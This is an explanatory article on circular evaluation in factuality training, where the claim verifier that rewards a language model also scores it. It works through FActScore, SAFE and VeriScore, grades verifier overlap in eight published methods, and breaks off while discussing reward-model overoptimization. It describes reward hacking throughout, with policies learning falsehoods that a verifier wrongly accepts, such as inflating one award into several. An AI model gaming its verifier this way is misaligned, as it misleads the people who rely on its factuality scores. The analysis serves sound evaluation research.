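# Circular evaluation in factuality training: when the verifier that gives the reward also scores the result

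## How one claim verifier becomes both the reward and the test

Factuality training adjusts a language model so that it states fewer falsehoods. In a common method for long answers, the model writes answers, an automatic checker estimates how much of each answer is true, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Researchers then measure whether the trained model states fewer falsehoods, often with the same checker or a closely related one, which makes the evaluation circular. Part of the measured gain may come from training the model to write falsehoods that the checker misses.

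A *claim verifier* is a pipeline that extracts claims from an answer, retrieves evidence for each claim and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The *policy* is the model being trained.

Claim verifiers exist because long answers have no answer key. A request for someone's biography has countless acceptable replies, with different facts in different orders, and comparing a reply with one reference text would penalize every true fact that the reference omits. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, contrast this with mathematics and programming, where software can confirm a result exactly. They also rule out asking a language model to grade the whole text at once, since even the best models hallucinate facts while grading. A single verdict would also be too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, counted between 26 and 41 separate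 facts per biography from three commercial systems of the time, and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

### From an answer to a score

One sentence from that data shows the procedure. Asked for a biography of Ylona Garcia, the model listed three television shows she had appeared in: ASAP (short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party), an instalment of Wansapanataym, and Maalaala Mo Kaya.

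Extraction turns this sentence into eight claims. The first four are that she has appeared in various shows, that she has appeared in ASAP, that ASAP stands for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party, and that ASAP is a TV show. Two more are that she has appeared in each of the other two programmes, and the last two are that those programmes are TV shows. Retrieval then looks for evidence on each claim, here in Wikipedia. In the verdict step, human annotators found support for the first four claims and none for her appearances in the other two programmes. They marked the last two claims irrelevant because those only elaborate on claims that had already failed. An automatic verifier replaces the annotators with a language model, the *judge*, which receives the retrieved passages and the claim and answers true or false.

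Write $T$ for the number of extracted claims and $S$ for the number of supported ones. *Factual precision* is $S/T$, here 4/8, since irrelevant claims earn nothing but still count in the total. The *detail level* is $S$ itself, here 4. Precision alone is easy to raise by saying less. An answer that stated only that Garcia appeared in ASAP would score a perfect 1. Many papers therefore report a combined score, F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a rough stand-in for recall:

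$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is zero when $S=0$. An answer counts as complete once it has $K$ supported claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used $K=26$ for biographies. If the Garcia sentence were the whole answer, its recall would be 4/26 and its F1@K about 0.24. The one-claim answer would score 0.07 despite its perfect precision.

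$K$ varies between studies because it is usually a median over the models each study included. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, fixed it at 20 for biographies, which would raise the score of the same Garcia sentence to 0.29. Studies also define $K$ differently. Song and colleagues take the median number of extracted claims, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes the median number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues consider $K$ semi-arbitrary and report the detail level directly.

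### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three claim verifiers dominate this literature. They share the three steps and differ in which claims they extract and where they look for evidence.

| Verifier | Claims extracted | Evidence | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | every atomic fact in the text | Wikipedia | factual precision |
| SAFE | every atomic fact, rewritten to stand alone, minus those a relevance check discards | Google Search | F1@K |
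| VeriScore | only claims that evidence could settle | Google Search, up to ten results per claim | F1@K |

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, and its automatic version checks claims against five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged. Because SAFE also covers other subjects, it adds one step to resolve vague references and another to decide whether a claim is worth checking. Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as the claim that 3.2 is a number. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. It resolves pronouns from neighbouring sentences, then uses the claim as the search query. When three raters compared claim lists from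 SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

These choices change the score even when the answer stays the same. VeriScore's rule would probably extract about three claims from the Garcia sentence, one per programme. Using the annotators' labels, precision would then be 1/3, compared with 1/2 under FActScore's extraction.

Both labels are weaker than they sound. *Unsupported* mostly means that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim. In a human check of 320 claims by Song and colleagues, the search results supported 176, contradicted nine and left 135 open, and VeriScore labels the last two groups unsupported. *Supported* means that the judge found the evidence sufficient, but judges make mistakes. Min and colleagues report that most of their ChatGPT-based judge's errors were accepting claims that the annotators had rejected. The share of false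 claims that a verifier labels supported is its *false-accept rate*, which matters a good deal once the verdicts influence training.

### From a score to a reward

In online reinforcement learning the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the verifier scores them on the spot, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Chen and colleagues sample four answers per prompt. Their method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, gives each well-formed answer the reward

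$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

and a reward of −1 to a malformed one. The first term is factual precision with a small correction that avoids division by zero, and the second pays for detail. The third guards against answers full of true statements that miss the question. In their main model $\lambda$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so precision does most of the work. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the group from each answer's reward. It reinforces answers with a positive difference and suppresses those with a negative one.

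A small invented example shows how the verifier's mistakes enter the reward. Suppose the four answers contain 19 claims each, and the verifier labels 15, 12, 12 and 9 of them supported. Ignoring the other terms, the rewards are 0.75, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, so the average is 0.60 and the first answer is 0.15 above it. If three of the 15 claims labeled supported in the first answer are false, correct labels would have tied it with the two middle answers. Its lead over them comes entirely from verifier error, and the update reinforces the three false claims along with the rest of the text.

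Offline preference training separates the scoring from the learning. The best-known case is FactTune, from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They generated ten short biographies for each person in their training set, scored all of them with FActScore, and formed every possible pair, up to 45 per person. In each pair the biography with the higher score became the preferred one, and they dropped ties. *FLAME* (2024) describes the same construction. Training then uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

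$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from that copy. $g(y)$ is positive when training has made $y$ more likely than it was at the start. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$. The verifier's verdicts affect the loss only by deciding which answer is $y_w$, and in a close pair one false accept is enough to swap the two.

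In offline training, the verifier scores a fixed set of answers once, while in online training it scores new answers throughout, so a policy that drifts towards a weakness in the verifier keeps being rewarded for it. Online training also needs a fast verifier. Chen and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

A verifier's verdicts can also influence training less visibly, by selecting the training data. Before the reinforcement stage, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on example answers. For each example, they scored ten candidates with VeriScore and kept the one with the highest precision. The *training verifier* is the one whose verdicts form the reward or select the training data, and the *evaluation verifier* is the one that produces the scores the paper reports.

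### Held-out prompts and held-out verifiers

Tian and colleagues split their 355 people into 296 for training and 59 for the test. FActScore rated 81% of the trained Llama-1 model's claims about the test people as correct, against 57% for a version with only ordinary fine-tuning. The trained model had never trained on biographies of those 59 people, so it could not have scored well by memorising which statements about them FActScore accepts. Held-out prompts like these test whether the model generalises to new questions.

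Testing on new people does not show whether the policy has learned what this particular verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose the verifier labels "won several awards for the film" as supported whenever the evidence mentions one award. A policy that trains on 296 people can learn to turn one award into several. It will then do the same for the other 59, and the same verifier will accept the claim again. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

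The case is partly real. Min and colleagues found a biography containing the claim that a film had earned its director various debut awards. Wikipedia's text included the same claim, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. A judge that saw only the text would have had good reason to accept the claim.

Scoring the model with a different verifier would expose the habit. A *held-out verifier* is an evaluation verifier that had no part in the reward, the training data or the choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the researchers decide to report). *Verifier overlap* is the opposite condition, and it comes in degrees. The training and evaluation verifiers may share an extractor, an evidence source, a judge model or a labelling rule without being the same program. An evaluation with new prompts and the old verifier can't show whether the gain depends on that verifier,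 so researchers have to use a different one to find out.

These verifiers agree well with human fact-checkers on the texts that researchers used to validate them, but the agreement depends on who wrote the text. Min and colleagues compared several automatic versions of FActScore with human labels. One version, a small Llama model that read retrieved passages, overstated the precision of InstructGPT by 14 percentage points and that of ChatGPT by 17, but was within 0.1 points for PerplexityAI, a system that writes with the help of a search engine. When a claim also had to pass a second test to count as supported, the first two errors fell to 1.4 and 0.4 points, but the third rose to almost 10. None of the three systems had been trained against the verifier. Training a policy against it shifts the policy's text towards whatever the verifier scores highly, so good agreement on text from other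 systems is weak evidence that the verifier will score this policy accurately.

The FactTune gain may still be real, but the results on the 59 held-out people could not have shown this on their own. Tian and colleagues saw the risk and had human raters and GPT-4 recheck their results.

### Why researchers reuse the verifier

Cost is the most obvious reason to use the same verifier for both the reward and the test. Min and colleagues estimate that human checking costs about $4 per answer, and Chen and colleagues cite that price to explain why their study has no human validation.

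There are also few automatic verifiers to choose from, and new ones tend to build on old ones. SAFE took over FActScore's prompt, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster metric, builds on VeriScore. The same quality can make a verifier attractive for both training and evaluation. Tian and colleagues cite FActScore's agreement with human judgement as a reason both to build preference pairs with it and to use it as their main evaluation metric. FactAlign, a 2024 method that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, uses SAFE scores to label its training answers and to report its results.

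Comparability is another reason to use a familiar verifier for the final scores. Amatya and colleagues examined five factuality methods and found that no base model or evaluation dataset was common to all five, so the published gains could not be ranked. A team that reports only scores from an unfamiliar held-out verifier makes comparison even harder. Chen and colleagues trained with their fast rewrite of VeriScore but used the original for the final scores, partly to stay consistent with earlier papers. They also present the switch as partial evidence that the policy had not overfitted to one judge, but concede that training against a single verification stack may have biased the model towards that stack's quirks.

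## Finding out what the training and evaluation verifiers share

Metric names don't reliably show how much two verifiers overlap. Two pipelines called VeriScore can use different models at every step, and a reward with a different name from the test metric can still use the same judge model and the same copy of Wikipedia. To find out how far a reported gain depends on its training verifier, a reader has to list the parts of both pipelines and compare them. Papers usually describe the reward in the methods section, but they may name the evaluation models in an appendix or a footnote, and they often put the prompts last.

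### The component checklist

Six questions are enough for the comparison. Answer each of them once for the training verifier and once for the evaluation verifier.

- Claim extractor: which model splits the answer, and what counts as a claim?
- Evidence: which source, which retriever, and how many passages of what length?
- Judge: which model gives the verdict, and which family does it belong to?
- Prompt: what do the instructions tell the judge to treat as an error?
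- Missing evidence: which label does a claim get when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it?
- Formula: how do the verdicts become one number?

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), a method whose training and evaluation verifiers differ in almost every respect. It is used to train the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. During training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions between the whole answer and eight retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. In the evaluation of long answers, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 extracts the claims, and gpt-4.1-mini checks them individually against ten shorter passages.

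How a verifier treats missing evidence is easy to overlook, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, and the evidence supports seven and neither supports nor contradicts the other three. VeriScore gives it a precision of 0.7, while Binary RAR gives it the full reward. Another answer makes nine supported claims and one that the evidence contradicts. Its precision is 0.9 and its Binary RAR reward is 0. The difference matters in practice because most unsupported claims are not contradicted by the evidence, as Song and colleagues found.

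An evaluation is harder to game when its scoring rule differs from the one used in training. Binary RAR's reward never penalises an open claim directly, but the evaluation counts it as an error. Even so, training cut Qwen3-8B's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while its supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A likely reason is that the policy cannot predict which of its shaky claims a document will contradict, so it earns the most reward by dropping most of them.

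The entry for evidence needs more detail than "web". Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google with a reference reply to each prompt and stored up to ten pages. The training judge is given only passages from that store, so a false claim about something the stored pages don't mention will pass. They accept this in exchange for speed. An evaluation that reused the same store would have the same gaps with any judge model.

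It also helps to record the policy's model family alongside the judge's. FactGRPO trains Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, and Binary RAR trains small Qwen3 models with a larger Qwen3 model as the judge. Models from the same family may have learned the same errors from similar training data. If the judge relies on memory when the passages are unclear, it could then accept the falsehoods that the policy tends to write.

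Small differences in the formula can matter too. FactGRPO's evaluation divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, $T$, while its reward divides it by $T+1$. If an answer makes 20 claims and all are supported, the evaluation's precision is 1 and the reward's precision term is 0.95. If an answer makes only one claim and it is supported, the evaluation's precision is still 1, but the reward term drops to 0.5. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the reward term increases with the number of claims even when precision stays the same.

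Where the code is public, it is a better source for the checklist than the paper. KnowRL, a 2026 method for short questions, bases part of its reward on a FActScore check of the model's reasoning. Amatya and colleagues found that the released code passes this reasoning to the scorer without its opening tag. This fault cut the extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer and left two fifths of the answers with none. Someone who had read only the paper would have described a different training verifier from the one in the code.

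### Indirect routes

A verifier can also shape the policy without being part of the reward, so a reader who lists only the online reward would miss its influence. For example, VeriScore was used to select FactGRPO's fine-tuning examples. That fine-tuning alone raised average precision from 45.0 to 55.9, nearly half of the final gain. The selection may not account for all of this improvement, because the same examples also taught the model to reason before answering.

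*Only Say What You Know* uses this route in the main training stage of its method, Calibration-Aware Generation. VeriScore scores each step of a model's reasoning, and a threshold turns the score into a label such as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely on the reliable steps, and the policy learns to imitate the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer. The paper also uses VeriScore to measure its headline results.

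The paper's check on its own training data has the same problem. On 1,000 samples, the rewriting raised the average VeriScore factuality from 67.79% to 79.80%. GPT-5 had used VeriScore's labels to decide what to remove, so we should expect some rise even if the labels were wrong. The researchers also used GPT-5 to test whether its own rewriting had introduced new information, and it judged 96% of the rewritten answers to be fully supported by the original text.

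The route that is hardest to spot runs through a learned reward model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called KLCF, whose reward needs no retrieval during reinforcement learning. The verifier does its work beforehand:

1. The base model writes eight answers to each question, and a small model extracts the claims.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labels each claim supported, refuted or undecided, using a local Wikipedia index from July 2025.
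3. The supported claims, after some filtering, become a checklist of facts for the policy to cover.
4. The supported and refuted claims become training data for a reward model, which learns to estimate without any documents whether a claim is true.

One of the evaluation metrics is FActScore. Li and colleagues found its original models expensive and its copy of Wikipedia outdated, so they replaced them with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the same July 2025 index. The FActScore of their 14B model rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, and they take gains like this as confirmation that a reward built on the model's internal knowledge is a reliable proxy for external checking. The result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the external checker had already labeled the claims used to build the reward.

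We don't know how many of the judge's mistakes reach the policy this way. The 14B reward model reached 83% accuracy on a balanced test set of 3,000 claims. Random errors in the labels should mostly cancel out when a model learns from hundreds of thousands of labels, but systematic errors are more likely to persist, and those are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

The evaluation verifier can also affect the result when its scores are used to choose checkpoints or settings. Li and colleagues tried six ways of weighting the parts of their reward, scored each on the test benchmarks, and reported the one with the best balance as their main result. They did not simply choose the highest score, since rewarding truthfulness alone gave a FActScore of 69.6% but greatly reduced recall. Still, the evaluation verifier's scores influenced which model they reported. Picking the best of several noisy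 results slightly exaggerates the gain, even when the policy has not learned to exploit the verifier.

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten benchmarks of general ability. They then used the same ten benchmarks as evidence that general ability survives the training. This overlap affects their claim about side effects much more than their claim about factuality, because the stopping rule did not involve the hallucination scores.

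These choices rarely have their own heading. Searching for phrases such as "early stopping", "best checkpoint" and "optimal weighting" can help find them, and the reader can then check which verifier produced the score used to make each choice.

### Four grades of overlap

Once the checklist is complete, the result falls into one of four grades.

| Grade | What training and evaluation share | Learned exploits that the evaluation can expose |
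|---|---|---|
| Identical verifier | judge model, evidence source and the way of checking claims | hardly any |
| Same pipeline, another model | the extraction and checking steps, and the evidence source | those that work only on the training models |
| Different pipeline or evidence | whichever of the two the researchers kept, or neither | those that depend on the part that changed |
| Gold answers or people | no automatic claim verifier in the evaluation | those that depend on a verifier's errors |

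A verifier belongs in the top row if the same judge, using the same documents, determines which claims are true in both training and evaluation. Faster code or a smaller extractor doesn't change that. KLCF therefore belongs there for its FActScore results, although its extractor differs and the verifier acted through a reward model during training.

Each reported number gets its own grade, since one paper can contain several. Binary RAR's results on long answers come from a different pipeline. Its results on PopQA and GPQA, two sets of short questions, use gold answers, meaning correct answers fixed in advance. Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

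A test that shares less with the training verifier can still be narrow. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the trained model to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training: 20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA. The gold answers therefore show that the model learned to decline questions it would have got wrong. This is a real improvement that can be measured without a claim verifier, but it is little evidence about the biographies.

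Even with gold answers, a bad formula can make a score misleading. KnowRL's accuracy on SimpleQA, another set of short questions, excludes questions the model declines. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model, it declined 93% of the questions, so its higher accuracy was based on the few it answered.

### FactGRPO, component by component

FactGRPO is a good case to work through because Chen and colleagues deliberately separated the two verifiers and describe both.

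| Component | Training | Evaluation | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extractor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | VeriScore's own fine-tuned extractor, based on Mistral | the task, but not the model |
| Evidence | Google Search | Google Search | yes |
| Judge | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | VeriScore's own fine-tuned verifier, based on Llama 3 | the family, but not the model |
| Prompt | instructions to a general-purpose model | models fine-tuned for each step | the task, but probably not the wording |
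| Missing evidence | unsupported | unsupported | yes |
| Formula | $S/(T+1)$, plus a bonus for relevance | $S/T$, with $S$ reported separately | nearly |

The grade is "same pipeline, another model". Under the evaluation verifier, average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0 to 68.1. The gain was smallest on LongFact, from 60.0 to 79.4, and largest on the hard part of Factory, a benchmark of difficult, human-checked prompts, where precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8. Supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0, so the policy did not improve precision by saying less.

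If the policy had learned a phrasing that Llama-3.3-70B wrongly labels as supported, the fine-tuned verifier would probably not make the same mistake, and part of the gain would disappear in the evaluation. The 23-point gain under the second set of models is therefore some evidence against that kind of exploit, though the evidence would be stronger if the two judges came from different model families.

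Other exploits would pass both verifiers. If a false story is common on the web, Google Search returns it in both training and evaluation. If the training extractor breaks a misleading sentence into harmless pieces, the evaluation extractor may well do the same, because both perform the same task. So Chen and colleagues seem about right to treat the split as partial evidence.

Model selection, like the fine-tuning examples, can add to the overlap indirectly. Chen and colleagues compared reward weights by their average scores on the six test benchmarks, so the evaluation verifier probably influenced their choice of main model.

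The training and evaluation judges are more clearly separated for helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training, while GPT-4o, a model from another developer, judged the final answers using a different prompt. A version trained offline on pairs ranked by VeriScore reached a precision of 67.8, practically the same as FactGRPO's 68.1, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for FactGRPO.

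### Overlap in eight published methods

The next table applies the grades to eight methods that used a claim verifier, or something close to one, in training. The methods are hand-picked and fairly well known, so the table shows what kinds of overlap occur but not how common they are in the field. The entries for FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL rely on the comparison by Amatya and colleagues. "At least the same pipeline" means that the same metric was used in training and evaluation, though the judge model may have changed.

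| Method | Role of the verifier in training | Main factuality score | Grade | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | FActScore ranks pairs of answers | FActScore | identical verifier | human raters and GPT-4 |
| FLAME | FActScore ranks pairs of answers | FActScore | at least the same pipeline | reference answers on TruthfulQA; GPT-4 on helpfulness |
| FactAlign | SAFE labels answers as desirable or not | SAFE | at least the same pipeline | FActScore on biographies |
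| KnowRL | FActScore on the reasoning, plus a verdict on the answer | accuracy on short questions | gold answers | multiple-choice science and mathematics questions |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-72B and a Wikipedia index label claims for the reward | FActScore with the same judge and index | identical verifier, through a reward model | GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-32B looks for contradictions in the whole answer | claim-by-claim check by gpt-4.1-mini | different pipeline | gold answers on PopQA and GPQA |
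| FactGRPO | VeriScore with Llama-3.3-70B gives the reward | original VeriScore | same pipeline, another model | GPT-4o on helpfulness; no human check |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | VeriScore labels reasoning steps | VeriScore | at least the same pipeline | tests on knowledge-intensive questions |

In six of the eight, the main score comes from a pipeline that also helped to train the policy. Most add another check, but few of these checks measure the same thing as the main score. A preference judge such as GPT-4o mostly measures how helpful an answer is, and gold answers cover short questions. FactAlign's second metric measures the factuality of long answers and uses another evidence source, but it is not fully independent because SAFE took its extraction prompt from FActScore. FactTune's human raters come closest to checking the main reported gain directly.

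The rival methods in a results table need grades too, since the overlap between training and evaluation verifiers can differ from row to row. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a model they had trained on a VeriScore reward. The VeriScore model's training used the same claim-extraction prompt as the evaluation, while Binary RAR's training did not extract claims, so any advantage from the shared prompt would have gone to the VeriScore model. With Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR still had the lower rate of unsupported claims, 37.5% against 40.6%, which makes the ranking more believable than either number alone.

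*Only Say What You Know* uses the same two rewards as baselines and evaluates with VeriScore, so the overlap again favours the VeriScore reward, though it did not help much. Qwen3-8B had an average F1 of 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training on VeriScore, and 65.8 after training on Binary RAR. Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than six points, from 61.5 to about 68. Training on the metric evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score on it, and overlap by itself does not show that a gain is false.

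Scoring every method on the same benchmark does not remove these differences. Amatya and colleagues scored five methods with VeriScore, the pipeline that FactGRPO's reward imitates, but FLAME was trained on a different one, FActScore.

### What a system card needs to disclose

Developers often report factuality in a system card, the document released with a model. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their definition of the hallucination rate from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5. But neither the metric's definition nor the name of the grading model is enough to grade the overlap between the training and evaluation verifiers.

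A reader would also need to know whether the developer used the grader, or an earlier version of it, to give rewards or filter training data. The evidence source matters too, because a new judge that searches the same documents can repeat the old one's mistakes. The developer would also have to state whether the factuality score influenced which checkpoint it released. These answers may differ between training stages, and a reward model from one stage can carry an older grader's labels into the next, as KLCF's does.

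Outsiders cannot tell from the scores what the training and evaluation verifiers share. With a research paper, they can at least check the code or write to the researchers, although Amatya and colleagues contacted all five groups whose methods they reproduced and had heard back from only one by the time of writing. If a system card does not mention whether the grader was used in training, the right checklist entry is "unknown". "Unknown" does not mean "held out", and it is not evidence of overlap either.

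## When a shared verifier inflates a gain and when it understates one

A list of the components that training and evaluation share shows where a reported gain could be wrong, but not whether it is too large or too small. A shared verifier often inflates the gain, but it can also make a real improvement look smaller than it is. The direction depends on how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake and on whether those rates change during training.

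Write $p$ for *true precision*, the share of extracted claims that really are true. The verifier accepts (that is, labels supported) a share $s$ of the true claims, which is its true-accept rate. It also accepts a share $f$ of the false ones, its false-accept rate. The precision it reports is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A perfect verifier has $s=1$ and $f=0$, which makes $q$ equal to $p$.

### Steady errors shrink a gain

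Suppose half of a base model's claims are true, and the verifier has $s=0.90$ and $f=0.20$. Out of 100 claims, it accepts 45 of the 50 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones, so $q=0.55$. Training then raises $p$ to 0.60 without changing the verifier's error rates. The verifier now accepts 54 of the 60 true claims and 8 of the 40 false ones, so $q=0.62$. The model has improved by 0.10, but the reported gain is only 0.07.

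Subtracting the old $q$ from the new one gives the general rule for constant $s$ and $f$:

$$\Delta q=(s-f)\,\Delta p$$

For any imperfect verifier, $s-f$ is below 1, so if the error rates stay steady, the measured gain is smaller than the true one. This holds even when the same verifier gives the training reward and scores the result.

The same factor determines how fast a policy learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics and code. In its error model, a wrong answer receives an average reward of $f$ and a right one receives $s$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the part common to both cancels and the policy learns only from the difference $s-f$. Random errors therefore mostly slow training, although they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

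### Inflation needs the error rates to move

Now let the false-accept rate change as well. The base model, $s$ and the starting $f$ are the same as before.

| What training changed | $p$ | $f$ | $q$ | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet (base model) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | | |
| more true claims | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| more true claims, and falsehoods that pass more often | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
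| only falsehoods that pass more often | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last row is the worst case, because the model's score rises ten points though it is no more truthful than before. The row above it is harder to interpret, because the improvement is real but the reported gain is 50% larger than it should be.

With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the measured gain splits into three parts:

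$$\Delta q=(s_0-f_0)\,\Delta p+p_1\,\Delta s+(1-p_1)\,\Delta f$$

In the third row these are 0.07 from better answers, nothing from $s$, and 0.08 from the higher false-accept rate. A fairly small rise in $f$ is enough to cancel the understatement. If $f$ had risen only to 0.275, the measured gain would have equaled the true gain, and any higher value of $f$ inflates it.

The middle term can also inflate the measured gain. A policy might learn to write full names and dates, which makes its true claims easier to confirm. If that raised $s$ from 0.90 to 0.95, it would add 0.03 to the measured gain without making any more claims true, though readers may well prefer answers that are easier to check.

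A higher $f$ doesn't prove that the policy has learned to fool the verifier, either. If the policy drops 25 of the 40 falsehoods that the verifier rejects among the base model's 100 claims, 75 claims remain, 25 of them false. The verifier still accepts 10 of those 25, so $f$ doubles to 0.40 although none of the remaining claims has changed. True precision rises by 0.167, from 0.50 to 0.67, and measured precision rises by 0.183, so the inflation is slight. In the third row of the table, by contrast, accepted falsehoods rise from 10 to 16 per 100 claims, so the policy must be producing new falsehoods that pass. Because $f$ is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires counting the accepted falsehoods in each answer.

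The formula also lets us test how fragile a published gain is. FactGRPO raised average precision from 45.0 to 68.1, but nobody has published $s$ and $f$ for those answers. If they were 0.90 and 0.20 for the untrained model and stayed constant during training, the true gain would be about 33 points, compared with the reported 23. If $f$ rose to 0.40 while $s$ stayed the same, the true gain would be about 20 points. For the whole gain to be illusory, $f$ would have to reach 0.56, meaning that the verifier accepted more than half of the trained model's false claims. That would be a large change. The starting values are only assumptions, but the example shows much more reason to doubt the size of a gain than its existence.

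### Why training raises the false-accept rate

As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false claims included.

A deliberately crude model of this process splits the base model's claims into three kinds. Half are true, and the verifier accepts 90% of them. Another 40% are false claims that it always rejects, and the last 10% are false claims that it always accepts, such as one award turned into several. These shares give the same starting values as before: $s=0.90$, $f=0.20$ and $q=0.55$. Each round of training doubles the weight of every accepted claim, leaves the weight of rejected claims unchanged, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

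| Rounds of training | True precision $p$ | False-accept rate $f$ | Measured precision $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the early rounds, the falsehoods that the verifier rejects disappear. True claims take most of their share, and falsehoods that the verifier accepts take the rest. After six rounds the true gain is 0.28 and the measured gain is 0.36. From then on, true precision falls while the score keeps rising slowly, because the verifier accepts these remaining falsehoods more often than it accepts true claims. If it accepted them at most 90% of the time, true precision would never fall in this model, though $f$ would still rise.

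In practice, training updates reward whole answers, and they can only amplify habits that the policy already sometimes shows. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a false accept *exploitable* only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. In the studies they survey, exploitability affected the outcome more than the verifier's initial error rate did.

A verifier that agrees with human labels before training may not agree with them afterwards, because that agreement reflects $s$ and $f$ for one mixture of claims, and training changes the mixture. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a verifier's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer, using 15 language models both to solve problems and to judge the solutions without a reference answer. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B had a false-accept rate of 0.32 on wrong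 mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak solver, and 0.83 on those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to make visible mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. Nearly all the judges accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions from stronger models, so the shared ancestry of the two Qwen models can't be the whole explanation.

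These figures compare different models, not one model before and after training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured the shift directly during reinforcement learning. A claim verifier can also consult documents, which should make it harder for a coherent falsehood to pass. The size of the change in Zhou and colleagues' data probably doesn't carry over to biographies, but the data do show that a false-accept rate isn't a fixed property of the verifier.

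### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is a standard reference for the idea that a score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. It studies reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

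The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. They described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started. For best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$, and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

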